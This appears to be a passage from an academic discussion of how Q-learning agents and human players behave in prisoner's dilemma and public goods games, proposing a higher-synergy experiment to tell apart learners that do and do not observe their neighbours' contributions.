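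Human behaviour is evidence against some models as descriptions of people. Q-learners that record both players' actions often learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that returns to cooperation after mutual defection. People in network experiments seldom switch to cooperation right after defecting among other defectors. The comparison is imperfect because the Q-learners played with one partner and the people played with several.

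The usual public goods experiment cannot distinguish learners that see others' actions from those that do not, because its synergy factor is too low. It is 0.4, and other-regarding Q-learners in the two lattice models began to cooperate only at 0.534 and 0.658, so both kinds of learner should end up free-riding. A long game with a synergy factor of about 0.7 and no known last round would be more informative. If Li and colleagues' turn-taking argument is right, learners that see their neighbours' contributions would sustain some cooperation in that game, while those that record only their own actions would not. Running the same game with people, showing others' contributions to some groups and hiding them from the rest, would test whether this is also true of human players.
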